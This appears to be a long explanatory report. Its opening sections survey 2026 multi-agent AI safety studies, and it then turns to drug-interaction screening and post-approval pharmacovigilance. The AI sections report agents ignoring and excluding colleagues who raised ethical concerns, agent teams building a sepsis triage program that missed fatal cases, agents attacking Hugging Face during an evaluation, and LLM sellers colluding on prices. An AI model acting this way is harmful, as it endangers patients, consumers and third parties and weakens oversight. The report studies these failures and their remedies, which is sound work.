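Groups of agents can go wrong even when every agent works for the same user. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with narrow assignments in a simulated consultancy, such as preparing financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole project, while a single agent doing the entire job always did. Some agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then left the senders out of later ones.

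In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this effect and remove it. In their main tests, either one agent did a programming job alone, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and any missed case was fatal.

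No program could meet both goals, so the test measures which one the agents sacrifice. If the program treats n of the 100 test patients, the average cost is 500 + 35n dollars, so the budget covers 14 treatments. But 28 of the patients had sepsis, so even a perfect program could catch only half of them within the budget. Catching 27, enough to exceed 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

The other job was to build a news recommender in a setting where most popular articles were misinformation. The table shows how far each model's safety score fell, in percentage points, when a team of agents did the work instead of one agent. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

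| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

For Mythos Preview, a 59-point loss means the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. But the same model had the smallest loss on the recommender. A single-agent test would not have predicted either result, and a team test on only one job would have been misleading about the other.

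Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the records of each sepsis run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting for testing cut the gap to 18.4 points, and also adjusting for noticing cut it to 16.8. Adjusting for all three behaviours cut it to 3.9, so together they accounted for 84% of the gap.

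This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents, but they could not assign the behaviours, so something else may have caused both the behaviour and the score. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Diffused responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis result, but at most a small part of the explanation for the news recommender result.

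Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's work (even with instructions to look for safety problems), giving them a group chat, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy combined a document listing the whole system's safety requirements with one agent in charge of safety that could change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's safety score by 31.8 points, more than the 24.1 points by which a single agent had outscored the team. It worked less well on the recommender, where Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent.

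The document seems to have helped in a different way from the safety lead. Teams that had only the document did not test or notice problems any more often, but their programs were somewhat safer, perhaps because each agent made more cautious choices in its own part of the code.

A deployer can give its own team of agents a safety lead. This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because no company is likely to let another's agent change all its files. Paliskara and colleagues make a similar point about shared workspaces, where agents can't assume that anyone is in charge.

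### Copies fail together, but mixed teams may misunderstand each other

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, partly because Anthropic's software made this easy, and the agents in Anthropic's migration conflict were also copies. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both team studies, so much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic or researchers it supported. Anthropic expects that agents in real use "won't all be Claudes". Whether the results overstate or understate the danger depends on whether groups of identical agents are riskier than mixed groups.

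Copies of a model are a concern partly because they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 copies of one model began building a game together, 18 of them gave their working version of the code the same name, which was only an inconvenience. The effect was more harmful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, lowering everyone's score.

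Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the similarity between copies of a model could spread dangerous behaviour, because whatever leads one copy to misbehave is likely to affect the others. He points to an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and one agent justified continuing on the grounds that the other agents were doing the same. He recommends that any model monitoring agents come from a different family (a line of related models), so it is less likely to share their faults.

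*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debate teams that use one model with teams that mix model families. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation between agents' answers was 0.886 in single-model teams and 0.735 in mixed teams. The paper also estimates that on these questions a single-model team, however large, is equivalent to at most about 1.2 fully independent agents, and a mixed team to at most about 1.9.

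A team whose members hold different opinions may also fail to use the right one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of differing agents did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, and failed to use its expertise even when the researchers told them which agent it was. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of agents running the same model often made identical guesses. Mixing models made the guesses more varied but did not improve the results.

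Copies of one model may understand each other better than different models do, because they are likely to phrase messages the same way, plan equally far ahead and make the same assumptions about who does what. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams of three, five of which combined different model families. All six coordinated worse than the average for the same models in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points, though they mostly did better on tasks that needed no coordination.

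One mixed team scored only 8.6 even after the researchers rotated its roles, compared with a single-model average of 11.9. The loss of 3.3 points is more than a quarter of that average. However, most of the mixed teams had only ten runs each, and the researchers suggested mismatched habits as an explanation but did not test it.

Markets provide the most direct comparison, because there the danger is that agents coordinate too well. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. He used inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of each. His measure of collusion is

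(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 when sellers earn what competition would give them and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly.

Markets with four copies of Claude reached 0.79, those with four copies of Gemini reached 0.72, and DeepSeek markets reached only 0.24. GPT markets showed no gain on this measure, but their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt buyers as well as the sellers' profits.

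Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, made markets more collusive than the two models' single-model markets would suggest, while adding Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, made them less collusive. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

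Testing each model only against copies of itself would also have given the wrong idea of who benefits. DeepSeek's model looked fairly harmless among its own copies, but it earned the most in mixed markets. Gemini kept prices high, and its rivals undercut it by a few cents and took more of the profit. Gemini gained the least of the three models that colluded, so an authority that looked only for the seller who raised prices would miss the two that gained more.

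The differences that weaken collusion may come from deployers rather than developers. When Keppo and colleagues paired an agent pursuing long-term profit with one pursuing only immediate profit, the price increase shrank from 22% to 10%. It shrank to 7% when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, but was still 21% when a larger model was paired with a smaller one. Deployers choose an agent's goals and data, so two companies using the same model could compete more than two companies using different ones.

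Copies of one model seem more dangerous than mixed groups when the harm comes from many agents doing the same thing, as in the flooded queue, or when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. The reverse seems true when agents have to fit their work together, but there is less evidence for this because few researchers have mixed models in shared workplaces. In Lee's markets, the result depended on which models took part, so a regulator could not rely on a mix of developers to keep prices down.

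## How drugs are screened for interactions before approval

In June 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mibefradil, a pill for high blood pressure and chest pain that Roche sold as Posicor. Roche withdrew it a year later, after ten months on sale. Mibefradil blocks some of the liver enzymes that break down other drugs, so an ordinary dose of one of those drugs could reach a dangerous level in a patient who also took mibefradil.

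When Roche withdrew mibefradil, the FDA (1998) explained that the drug's first label had described this effect and named three drugs that could build up to dangerous levels. In December 1997, after serious reactions in several patients, the FDA added two cholesterol drugs. By June 1998 its list had grown to 26 drugs, including antibiotics, antidepressants and cancer drugs, which the FDA considered too many and too varied to handle with a label. Mibefradil also offered no special benefit over other treatments.

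Some of the FDA's advisers foresaw the problem before the agency approved mibefradil. The Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR* reports that one of them, the physician and biostatistician Lemuel Moye, warned that patients would take the drug in "combinations of drugs which have ramifications yet unknown". His committee voted five to three to recommend approval.

The list grew so long because mibefradil blocks two enzymes, CYP3A4 and CYP2D6, that break down many drugs. *Creation of a new class of radiosensitizers for glioblastoma* reports that CYP3A4 breaks down roughly 60% of drugs and CYP2D6 roughly 25%. This one property made mibefradil dangerous with dozens of drugs, and anyone who knew which drugs depend on those enzymes could have predicted much of the list without testing each pair.

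One of the three drugs on the first label was terfenadine (brand name Seldane), an allergy drug. CYP3A4 normally turns almost all of it into another substance, fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (1997), if something blocks this conversion, terfenadine builds up and interferes with potassium channels in the heart. This delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval and can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm called torsades de pointes.

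NEJM Clinician (1990) describes a 39-year-old woman who had taken terfenadine and an antibiotic for eight days when she added ketoconazole, an antifungal drug that blocks CYP3A4. About three days later she began to faint, and doctors found torsades de pointes. She was taking the recommended dose of terfenadine. According to the FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*, she had started the ketoconazole on her own.

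Researchers then gave six healthy volunteers terfenadine for a week before adding ketoconazole. NEJM Clinician (1993) reports that all six developed longer QT intervals and had measurable terfenadine in their blood, and four had to stop taking ketoconazole in less than a week. Tests of terfenadine alone had shown little sign of this danger. *Beyond Body Weight* notes that both humans and laboratory animals break terfenadine down efficiently, so its level in the blood normally stays low.

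Terfenadine was still popular in 1996, with 6.5 million prescriptions for Seldane products between January and November, according to manufacturer figures reported by The Spokesman-Review. In January 1997, six months after approving fexofenadine as a drug in its own right, the FDA proposed withdrawing terfenadine. The manufacturer stopped distributing it in February 1998 (FDA, 1998).

### Testing mechanisms instead of pairs

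With 1,000 drugs on the market, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and one new drug adds another 1,000. Drug companies avoid testing most of these pairs by measuring how a new drug affects a few enzymes and how those enzymes affect it. They do the same for transporters, proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. If two drugs rely on the same protein, the separate results for each can reveal a risk even if nobody has tested the drugs together.

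The current standard is M12, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules. The US version is FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024). The announcement of FDA's *ICH M12 Drug-Drug Interaction Studies Final Guidance* (2024) describes M12 as the first globally harmonised guidance on these interactions. M12 took effect in the European Union on 30 November 2024, according to *ICH M12 Guideline on Drug Interaction Studies*. In the United States it is a recommendation, and companies can use other methods if they justify them.

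The drug that causes an interaction is the *precipitant*, and the drug whose level changes is the *object*. Older documents call them the perpetrator and the victim. When a patient takes mibefradil with terfenadine, mibefradil is the precipitant and terfenadine is the object. A company has to test a new drug in both roles, since a drug can block an enzyme without being broken down by it. Two drugs can also affect each other, in which case each is both precipitant and object.

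A precipitant that acts as an *inhibitor* blocks an enzyme, so the object stays in the body longer and may become toxic. One that acts as an *inducer* makes the body produce more of the enzyme, so the object disappears faster and may stop working.

### Laboratory tests and the first cut-off

To test a drug as an object, meaning a drug that other drugs may affect, researchers first expose it to human liver enzymes or liver cells to see which enzymes break it down, generally before giving it to patients. Before the large final trials, they also run a mass balance study, which measures how much of a dose leaves people's bodies by each route. Under M12, researchers generally need to run a human study for any enzyme responsible for at least 25% of the drug's elimination.

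To test the drug as a precipitant, researchers check whether it inhibits seven major enzymes and nine transporters. For a simple inhibitor, they measure the inhibition constant, Ki, which is roughly the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity. A low Ki means a potent inhibitor. They compare Ki with the highest concentration of the drug that patients are likely to have in their blood, counting only the part that is free to act and not bound to blood proteins. The company can normally rule out a risk to a liver enzyme if

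highest free concentration ÷ Ki < 0.02.

For example, if Ki is 5 micromoles per litre and the highest free concentration is 0.05, the ratio is 0.01 and the drug passes. If the highest free concentration is 0.5, the ratio is 0.1 and the company has to investigate further. At the cut-off, the enzyme keeps about 98% of its normal activity. This wide margin for error is sensible because the liver may be exposed to more of the drug than a blood sample indicates.

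Oral drugs need a separate check for CYP3A enzymes in the gut, where the drug's concentration can be much higher. Researchers divide the largest dose by 250 millilitres, as if it were dissolved in a glass of water, and rule out a risk if the result is less than ten times Ki. The transporters have their own cut-offs, but these are based on limited published data.

Some inhibitors permanently disable enzyme molecules, so their effect grows with time. For example, the body breaks mibefradil down into a substance that binds irreversibly to CYP3A4. To detect this kind of inhibition, researchers leave the drug and the enzyme together before measuring the enzyme's activity. They then compare how fast the drug disables the enzyme with how fast the body normally loses and replaces it. If the drug would raise the total rate of loss by less than 25%, they can rule out a risk. The calculation uses five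 times the highest free concentration of the drug in the blood, which again leaves a margin.

Permanent inhibition can also outlast the drug. The liver normally replaces half of its CYP3A4 in about 36 hours, so it needs about three days after the inhibitor is gone to restore three-quarters of what it lost. Mibefradil therefore remained dangerous after patients stopped taking it. According to *FDA withdraws channel blocker* (1998), four patients who switched from it to other drugs went into shock within 12 hours, and one died. Roche then told doctors to wait seven days before starting the new drug.

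To look for induction, researchers expose liver cells from at least three donors to the drug and measure the messenger RNA from which the cells make each enzyme. They investigate further if the drug at least doubles the amount of this RNA in cells from any one donor and larger doses have a larger effect. One donor is enough because donors respond differently, and an average could hide a strong response in one of them.

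### Calculating the rise in exposure

If a drug fails a cut-off, the next step is to estimate how much it would change the level of other drugs. Researchers measure a patient's exposure to a drug as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the area under a graph of the drug's concentration in the blood over time. For an object and a simple inhibitor, the rise in exposure is

AUC with inhibitor ÷ AUC without inhibitor = 1 / (fm/(1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm)).

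Here fm is the fraction of the object drug's elimination that depends on the inhibited enzyme, I is the concentration of the inhibitor at the enzyme, and Ki is the inhibition constant. The fraction eliminated by other routes is 1 − fm.

The formula follows from how quickly the body clears the object drug. If normal clearance is set to 1, the inhibitor divides the part that depends on the enzyme, fm, by 1 + I/Ki and leaves the rest unchanged. The remaining clearance is therefore fm/(1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm). Exposure is inversely proportional to clearance, so it rises by a factor of 1 divided by the remaining clearance.

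Suppose the enzyme handles 90% of the object's elimination, so fm is 0.9, and the inhibitor's concentration is nine times its Ki, so I/Ki is 9. The enzyme then has a tenth of its normal activity, and its contribution to clearance falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The other routes still contribute 0.1, so total clearance falls to 0.19 of its normal value and exposure rises about 5.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.19).

The table shows the rise for objects that depend on the enzyme to different degrees.

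| Share of elimination through the enzyme (fm) | I/Ki = 0.02 | I/Ki = 1 | I/Ki = 9 | Enzyme completely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Even the strongest inhibitor can't raise exposure by more than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − fm). Exposure can therefore at most double for an object drug that depends on the enzyme for half of its elimination, but it can rise many times over for one that depends on the enzyme almost entirely, as terfenadine depends on CYP3A4. The table also shows why a 25% share is a reasonable threshold for starting human studies, since below it even complete inhibition raises exposure by less than a third.

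The M12 version of the formula also covers permanent inhibition, induction and the gut. Suppose the gut wall normally destroys half of a swallowed dose, and the same inhibitor reduces the enzyme's activity there to a tenth of normal. The amount reaching the liver then rises 1.8-fold, and the total rise becomes 5.3 × 1.8, or about 9.6-fold. If a drug both inhibits and induces the enzyme, researchers should also calculate each effect separately, since an overestimate of one could hide the other.

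If the calculated ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25, the company usually needs no further tests of the drug as a precipitant for that enzyme. The company can also run a more elaborate, physiologically based simulation of both drugs moving through the organs over time. This can cover changing concentrations and different dosing schedules, but it needs many more measurements.

This approach can cover many pairs of drugs. One commercial calculator based on the FDA's formula has data on more than 400 precipitants and 200 objects. Those roughly 600 sets of data cover as many as 80,000 pairs, although many of them do not share an enzyme.

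### How well the predictions match human trials

Nguyen, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Working Models for Drug–Drug Interactions*, compared predictions from the FDA's formulas with the results of 44 human studies of 18 drugs from Boehringer Ingelheim, their employer. The simplest formulas, which resemble the cut-offs above, rarely missed a real interaction but often predicted interactions that did not occur. The researchers recommend using these formulas early to rule out risks, and using the more detailed formula only for drugs that the simple ones do not clear. This order seems sensible because a missed interaction can injure patients, while a false alarm leads to another study.

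In *Quantitative prediction of intravenous drug interactions caused by cytochromes P450 inhibitors*, Tuloup, Tod and Bourguignon (2026) tested whether a similar formula predicts the size of an interaction. They collected 87 exposure ratios for 33 intravenous drugs. Their formula multiplies the fraction of elimination that depends on the enzyme by the fraction of the enzyme's activity that the inhibitor blocks, subtracts the product from 1 to get the fraction of clearance that remains, and divides 1 by that fraction. With the numbers from the worked example, this gives 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which is again 5.3.

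In the data set aside for validation, 85% of the predictions were between half and twice the observed ratio. This standard is generous for small interactions. If exposure rises 1.8-fold, a prediction of no change still counts as a success. Of the 77 ratios that Tuloup and colleagues list for building their formula, 61 are between 0.5 and 2, so someone who always predicted no interaction would have succeeded 79% of the time. The formula succeeded 95% of the time on the data used to build it, so it has predictive value, but less than its success rate suggests.

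They also estimated the formula's inputs from earlier human studies. A company with a new drug has to rely more on laboratory measurements, which is harder. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study of 11 AstraZeneca drugs in which a simple formula predicted 84% of interactions to within a factor of two, compared with 58% for a more detailed simulation. More detail does not always help when some of it is uncertain. The more recent paper *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite* reports a simulation of a liver transporter that predicted 27 of 30 exposure ratios (90%) to within a factor of two, and 83% under a stricter standard.

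One major uncertainty is I, the inhibitor's concentration at the enzyme. Researchers can measure a drug in the blood, but the enzyme is inside liver cells, where the concentration may differ. If the true concentration in the worked example were half the assumed one, the rise would be 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold. *Improved predictions of time-dependent drug-drug interactions by determination of cytosolic drug concentrations* tests 12 ways of choosing the liver and gut concentrations against 21 documented interactions.

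Errors in fm matter most when an object drug depends heavily on one enzyme. If the true fm were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the same inhibitor would raise exposure 6.9-fold, and the maximum rise would double from 10-fold to 20-fold. A company therefore needs especially accurate measurements of fm for the drugs most at risk.

### Human trials with index drugs

If the laboratory results and calculations can't rule out a risk, the company tests the drug in people. It usually starts with an *index drug*, a well-studied drug that represents all those that act on the same enzyme. The choice of index drug depends on whether the new drug might be the precipitant or the object. M12 gives examples of index drugs.

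| Enzyme | Index object, to test whether the new drug is a precipitant | Index inhibitor, to test whether the new drug is an object |
|---|---|---|
| CYP1A2 | caffeine | fluvoxamine |
| CYP2C19 | omeprazole | fluconazole |
| CYP2D6 | dextromethorphan | paroxetine |
| CYP3A | midazolam | itraconazole |

To find out whether a new drug inhibits CYP3A, researchers can measure healthy volunteers' exposure to midazolam, a sedative, with and without the new drug. The same volunteers usually take part in both stages, which removes much of the variation between people. Researchers give the new drug at its highest recommended dose and shortest dosing interval, so that the trial shows the largest effect patients are likely to experience. The new drug is a strong inhibitor if it raises midazolam exposure at least 5-fold, a moderate inhibitor if it raises it 2-fold to 5-fold, and a weak inhibitor if it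 raises it 1.25-fold to 2-fold.

An index object drug must be very sensitive to the enzyme. For its level to rise 5-fold when an inhibitor blocks its breakdown in the liver, it must depend on the enzyme for at least 80% of its elimination, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. If a new drug has no effect on such a sensitive object drug, researchers can assume that it has no important effect on less sensitive ones either. The index object drug must also be safe at the higher levels that the trial may produce, so researchers sometimes reduce its dose. They can therefore use midazolam to learn how a new drug would affect terfenadine's breakdown without exposing volunteers to terfenadine's effect on the heart.

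When the new drug may be the object of an interaction, researchers reverse the trial and give it with a strong index inhibitor of the enzyme that breaks it down, such as itraconazole. If exposure to the new drug does not change, they can normally rule out the same interaction with all other inhibitors of that enzyme. If exposure rises sharply, they expect other strong inhibitors to have a similar effect, and may run another trial or a simulation for moderate ones. They also usually test the new drug with a strong inducer, such as the antibiotic rifampin.

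Researchers can sometimes replace one of these trials with a study of people whose genes leave them without a working form of an enzyme. If CYP2D6 breaks down a drug, people who lack working CYP2D6 should have about as much exposure to the drug as people taking a strong CYP2D6 inhibitor. Researchers can compare people with and without the working enzyme, without giving anyone a second drug.

Companies can also combine several tests in a "cocktail" trial, in which volunteers take index objects for different enzymes at the same time. This works only if the index objects do not interact with one another, or if researchers understand those interactions well enough to correct for them.

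Transporters have no suitable index drugs, because the available drugs usually depend on or affect several proteins at once. Companies therefore test drugs that patients are likely to take with the new one. The results are useful to doctors prescribing those drugs but less informative about others. Index drugs for enzymes are also imperfect. Itraconazole, for example, blocks two transporters as well as CYP3A, so a rise in exposure to the new drug may not come from blocking CYP3A alone.

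### Turning a result into a warning

A change in exposure matters only if it makes the object drug less safe or less effective. Some drugs are harmless at five times the usual level, while others become dangerous after a small increase. Researchers therefore try to set a no-effect range for each object drug, within which doctors don't need to act. When they know too little about the effects of different levels, they often use 80% to 125% of normal exposure, which is stricter than most drugs need.

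If an interaction takes exposure outside this range, the company and regulator decide what to tell doctors on the label. They can advise against the combination, or recommend a different dose, a temporary break from one drug, extra blood tests or a replacement drug. Taking the drugs at different times can help if they interact mainly during absorption, but it would do little against an inhibitor that disables an enzyme for days.

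Mibefradil shows how this last step can fail even when laboratory tests find the problem. Its label described the enzyme effect but at first named only three drugs that were dangerous to take with it, so doctors had to work out most of the others themselves. The Los Angeles Times found that the warnings about other drugs began on the 278th line of the label, in tiny type. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told the newspaper that the agency had hoped doctors would follow the label's advice more closely.

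### Interactions that this screening can miss

Two drugs can have harmful effects that add up even if neither changes the other's concentration. For example, both may lengthen the QT interval by acting directly on the heart. Tests of liver enzymes would not reveal this, and M12 does not cover such interactions. The combined effect can also be hard to predict from the separate effects. According to Pharmacy Times, two drugs competing for the same site on a potassium channel will probably have little more effect together than the stronger one has alone.

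M12 also leaves out some ways in which drugs change each other's concentrations, such as when one drug reduces stomach acid and so affects how the body absorbs another. It doesn't cover some newer kinds of medicine either, including peptides. Other guidelines may deal with these cases, but a good result under M12 doesn't rule out interactions of these kinds.

Combinations of three or more drugs cause a different problem. Suppose enzyme A accounts for 50% of a drug's elimination, enzyme B for 45%, and other routes for 5%. A second drug reduces A's activity to a tenth of normal, and a third does the same to B.

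| Drugs taken with the object | Remaining clearance | Rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| inhibitor of A | 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 1.8-fold |
| inhibitor of B | 0.50 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.595 | 1.7-fold |
| both inhibitors | 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.145 | 6.9-fold |

Each inhibitor alone raises exposure to the object drug less than 2-fold, because the other enzyme can still clear it. Together the inhibitors block both main routes of clearance, and exposure rises almost 7-fold. Multiplying the two separate rises would predict only about a 3-fold increase. Doctors who rely on trials of each pair might therefore think a dangerous combination of all three drugs is safe.

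Researchers can predict this case if they know how much of the object drug each enzyme handles, because the same calculation covers both inhibitors. M12 recommends using laboratory results, human studies and simulations together to assess such combinations. But someone has to think of the combination first, and patients, especially older ones, may take many drugs at once.

A patient's genes can have a similar effect. Someone who lacks enzyme B already has 1.8 times the usual exposure to this object drug before taking another drug. Adding the inhibitor of A leaves only a tenth of normal clearance, so exposure rises to ten times the usual level. In a trial that included only people with normal enzyme B, the inhibitor would have raised exposure to only 1.8 times the usual level.

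Most interaction trials use healthy volunteers, who avoid other medicines, alcohol, tobacco and certain foods as far as possible. This makes the effect of the two drugs easier to measure, but many patients differ from these volunteers. Liver disease can slow the breakdown of a drug such as terfenadine even when the patient takes no inhibitor. Inflammation can also reduce the production of liver enzymes. If an antibody drug then relieves the inflammation, enzyme production may recover and lower the patient's exposure to other drugs, even though the antibody does not act on the enzymes directly.

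Companies can plan interaction checks in larger patient trials, which are closer to ordinary medical use. These checks need accurate records of when each patient took each drug, and enough patients taking the combination to measure an effect. Rare combinations may not appear until after approval, when regulators have to look for them in reports of harm from the wider population.

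## How drug regulators find harmful combinations after release

Bayer launched the cholesterol drug cerivastatin (Baycol) in the United States in February 1998. About 100 days later, the company had reports of seven users who had either rhabdomyolysis, a muscle breakdown that can cause kidney failure and death, or blood tests that suggested severe muscle damage. Six of the seven were American, and five of those six also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug.

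An estimated 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, in *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004), put the probability that five of the six patients would be taking it by chance at about 1 in 220 million. Even if 10% of users had taken gemfibrozil, the probability would still be only about 1 in 18,000.

In July 1998, the cerivastatin label began to mention rhabdomyolysis and advised doctors to generally avoid combining the drug with gemfibrozil. In December 1999, more than 18 months after the first six American cases, Bayer told doctors never to prescribe the two drugs together. It withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001.

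A short experiment could have settled the question much earlier. In a trial that other researchers published in 2002, ten people took gemfibrozil for three days and a single dose of cerivastatin on the third. Gemfibrozil increased their exposure to cerivastatin about 5.6-fold on average, so a 0.3-milligram dose acted like 1.7 milligrams, twice the highest dose the FDA ever approved. A Bayer committee recommended a study of this kind in December 1999 and discussed the results in April 2001, but the company never published them.

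The December 1999 warning seems to have changed little. In the six months before September 1999, 63% of patients with confirmed rhabdomyolysis while on cerivastatin were also taking gemfibrozil. The share was 70% in the next six months, during which the warning was issued, and 62% in the five months after that.

Psaty and colleagues relied on company documents made public in a lawsuit, which may give an incomplete picture. According to Science News' *Dangerous Practices*, they had also worked as paid expert witnesses in the litigation. But the case counts and dates come from Bayer's own records.

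Regulators can act much faster on a similar number of reports. Between September 1998 and July 1999, US health authorities received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention checked populations with more complete reporting and recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. A large study later confirmed the link.

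### Who has to report, and how fast

US law requires drug companies to collect, review and report suspected adverse reactions to their products. Doctors and patients can also report them to the FDA voluntarily. The FDA received 286,755 reports in 2001.

Under section 314.80 of the US federal drug regulations, a company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected (not already described on the label). Companies generally include other reactions in periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. European Union law sets a 15-day limit for all serious reactions and a 90-day limit for non-serious ones that occur in the EU. Under the US rule, a warning on the label can therefore delay later reports of the same reaction, even if cases become more common.

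Each report describes one patient's reaction and lists the drugs the patient took. The reporter marks at least one drug as a suspect and can list others as taken at the same time, or name a set of drugs as having interacted. Few reporters name an interaction, so analysts studying a pair of drugs usually count every report that lists both, whatever the reporter suspected. This means a doctor can supply evidence for an interaction without having heard of it. Reports about AI agents could supply the same kind of evidence only if they named the models on both sides, which a deployer may not know.

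When cerivastatin was on the market, US rules specified what companies had to report but left unclear who had to act on it. Bayer's scientists found that rhabdomyolysis was reported at 20 times the rate for cerivastatin as for atorvastatin, a rival drug, in patients who took neither gemfibrozil nor a second statin. Psaty and colleagues found no evidence that the company published this analysis or gave it to regulators. They argue that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its own product caused harm, and that an independent group should do this instead. The FDA was also short of money for monitoring drug safety after approval. Since 1992, it had been able to hire more staff with the fees companies paid for drug reviews, but Congress barred it from spending those fees on this monitoring.

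### Finding a reaction that appears too often

A database of reports shows how many people had a reaction to a drug, but not how many took it without one. Analysts therefore check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. An unusually large share is a *signal*, a statistical sign of possible harm that still needs to be confirmed.

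*A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007) gives the following counts for cerivastatin from the World Health Organization's international database at the end of 2004. The totals for other drugs are approximate.

| | Rhabdomyolysis | Other reactions only | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 3,022 | 6,159 | 9,181 |
| All other drugs | 3,299 | 3,187,500 | 3,190,800 |

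The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = (3,022 ÷ 9,181) ÷ (3,299 ÷ 3,190,800) = 32.9% ÷ 0.103% ≈ 320.

*Development of a drug risk analysis and assessment system* gives the British regulator's rule for a signal, which requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Cerivastatin, with a PRR of 320, easily meets the rule. The PRR compares shares of reports, so this does not mean that the drug's users were 320 times as likely to develop rhabdomyolysis. By 2004, the withdrawal and the lawsuits had encouraged many more people to report this reaction.

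The ratio also can't show whether cerivastatin was dangerous mainly in combination. Of the 3,022 patients in the top left cell, 1,084 had also taken gemfibrozil. When all reports that mention gemfibrozil are excluded, the PRR is still about 260. Cerivastatin was therefore a problem by itself, and a different comparison is needed to find out whether gemfibrozil made it worse.

### Working out what to expect from a pair

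To study a pair of drugs, analysts divide the reports into four groups: those that list neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. They use the first three groups to predict the risk in the fourth, either adding or multiplying the drugs' separate risks, as in the earlier example of a seller and a buyer.

Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger (2007), in *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database*, tested both the additive and multiplicative models on the FDA's database. One pair was cisapride, a stomach drug, and the antibiotic erythromycin. Torsades de pointes, the dangerous heart rhythm that terfenadine can cause, made up 6.2 of every 1,000 reactions reported with cisapride alone, 2.7 with erythromycin alone and 0.24 with neither. If the risks add, the share with both drugs should be 6.2 + 2.7 − 0.24, or about 8.7 per 1,000. If they multiply,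 it should be 6.2 × 2.7 ÷ 0.24, or about 70. The actual share was 22 per 1,000, far above the additive prediction and far below the multiplicative one.

The next table applies the same calculation to all four known interactions that they tested.

| Pair | Reaction | Observed | Expected if risks add | Expected if risks multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simvastatin and ciclosporin | muscle disease | 25 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
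| methotrexate and diclofenac | bone marrow depression | 27 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| terfenadine and ketoconazole | torsades de pointes | 7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| cisapride and erythromycin | torsades de pointes | 16 | 6.3 | 50.7 |

The additive model gave a statistically significant signal for all four pairs. The multiplicative model gave one for methotrexate with diclofenac and nearly gave one for simvastatin with ciclosporin, but it missed the other two pairs. Neither model gave a false alarm for four pairs with no known interaction.

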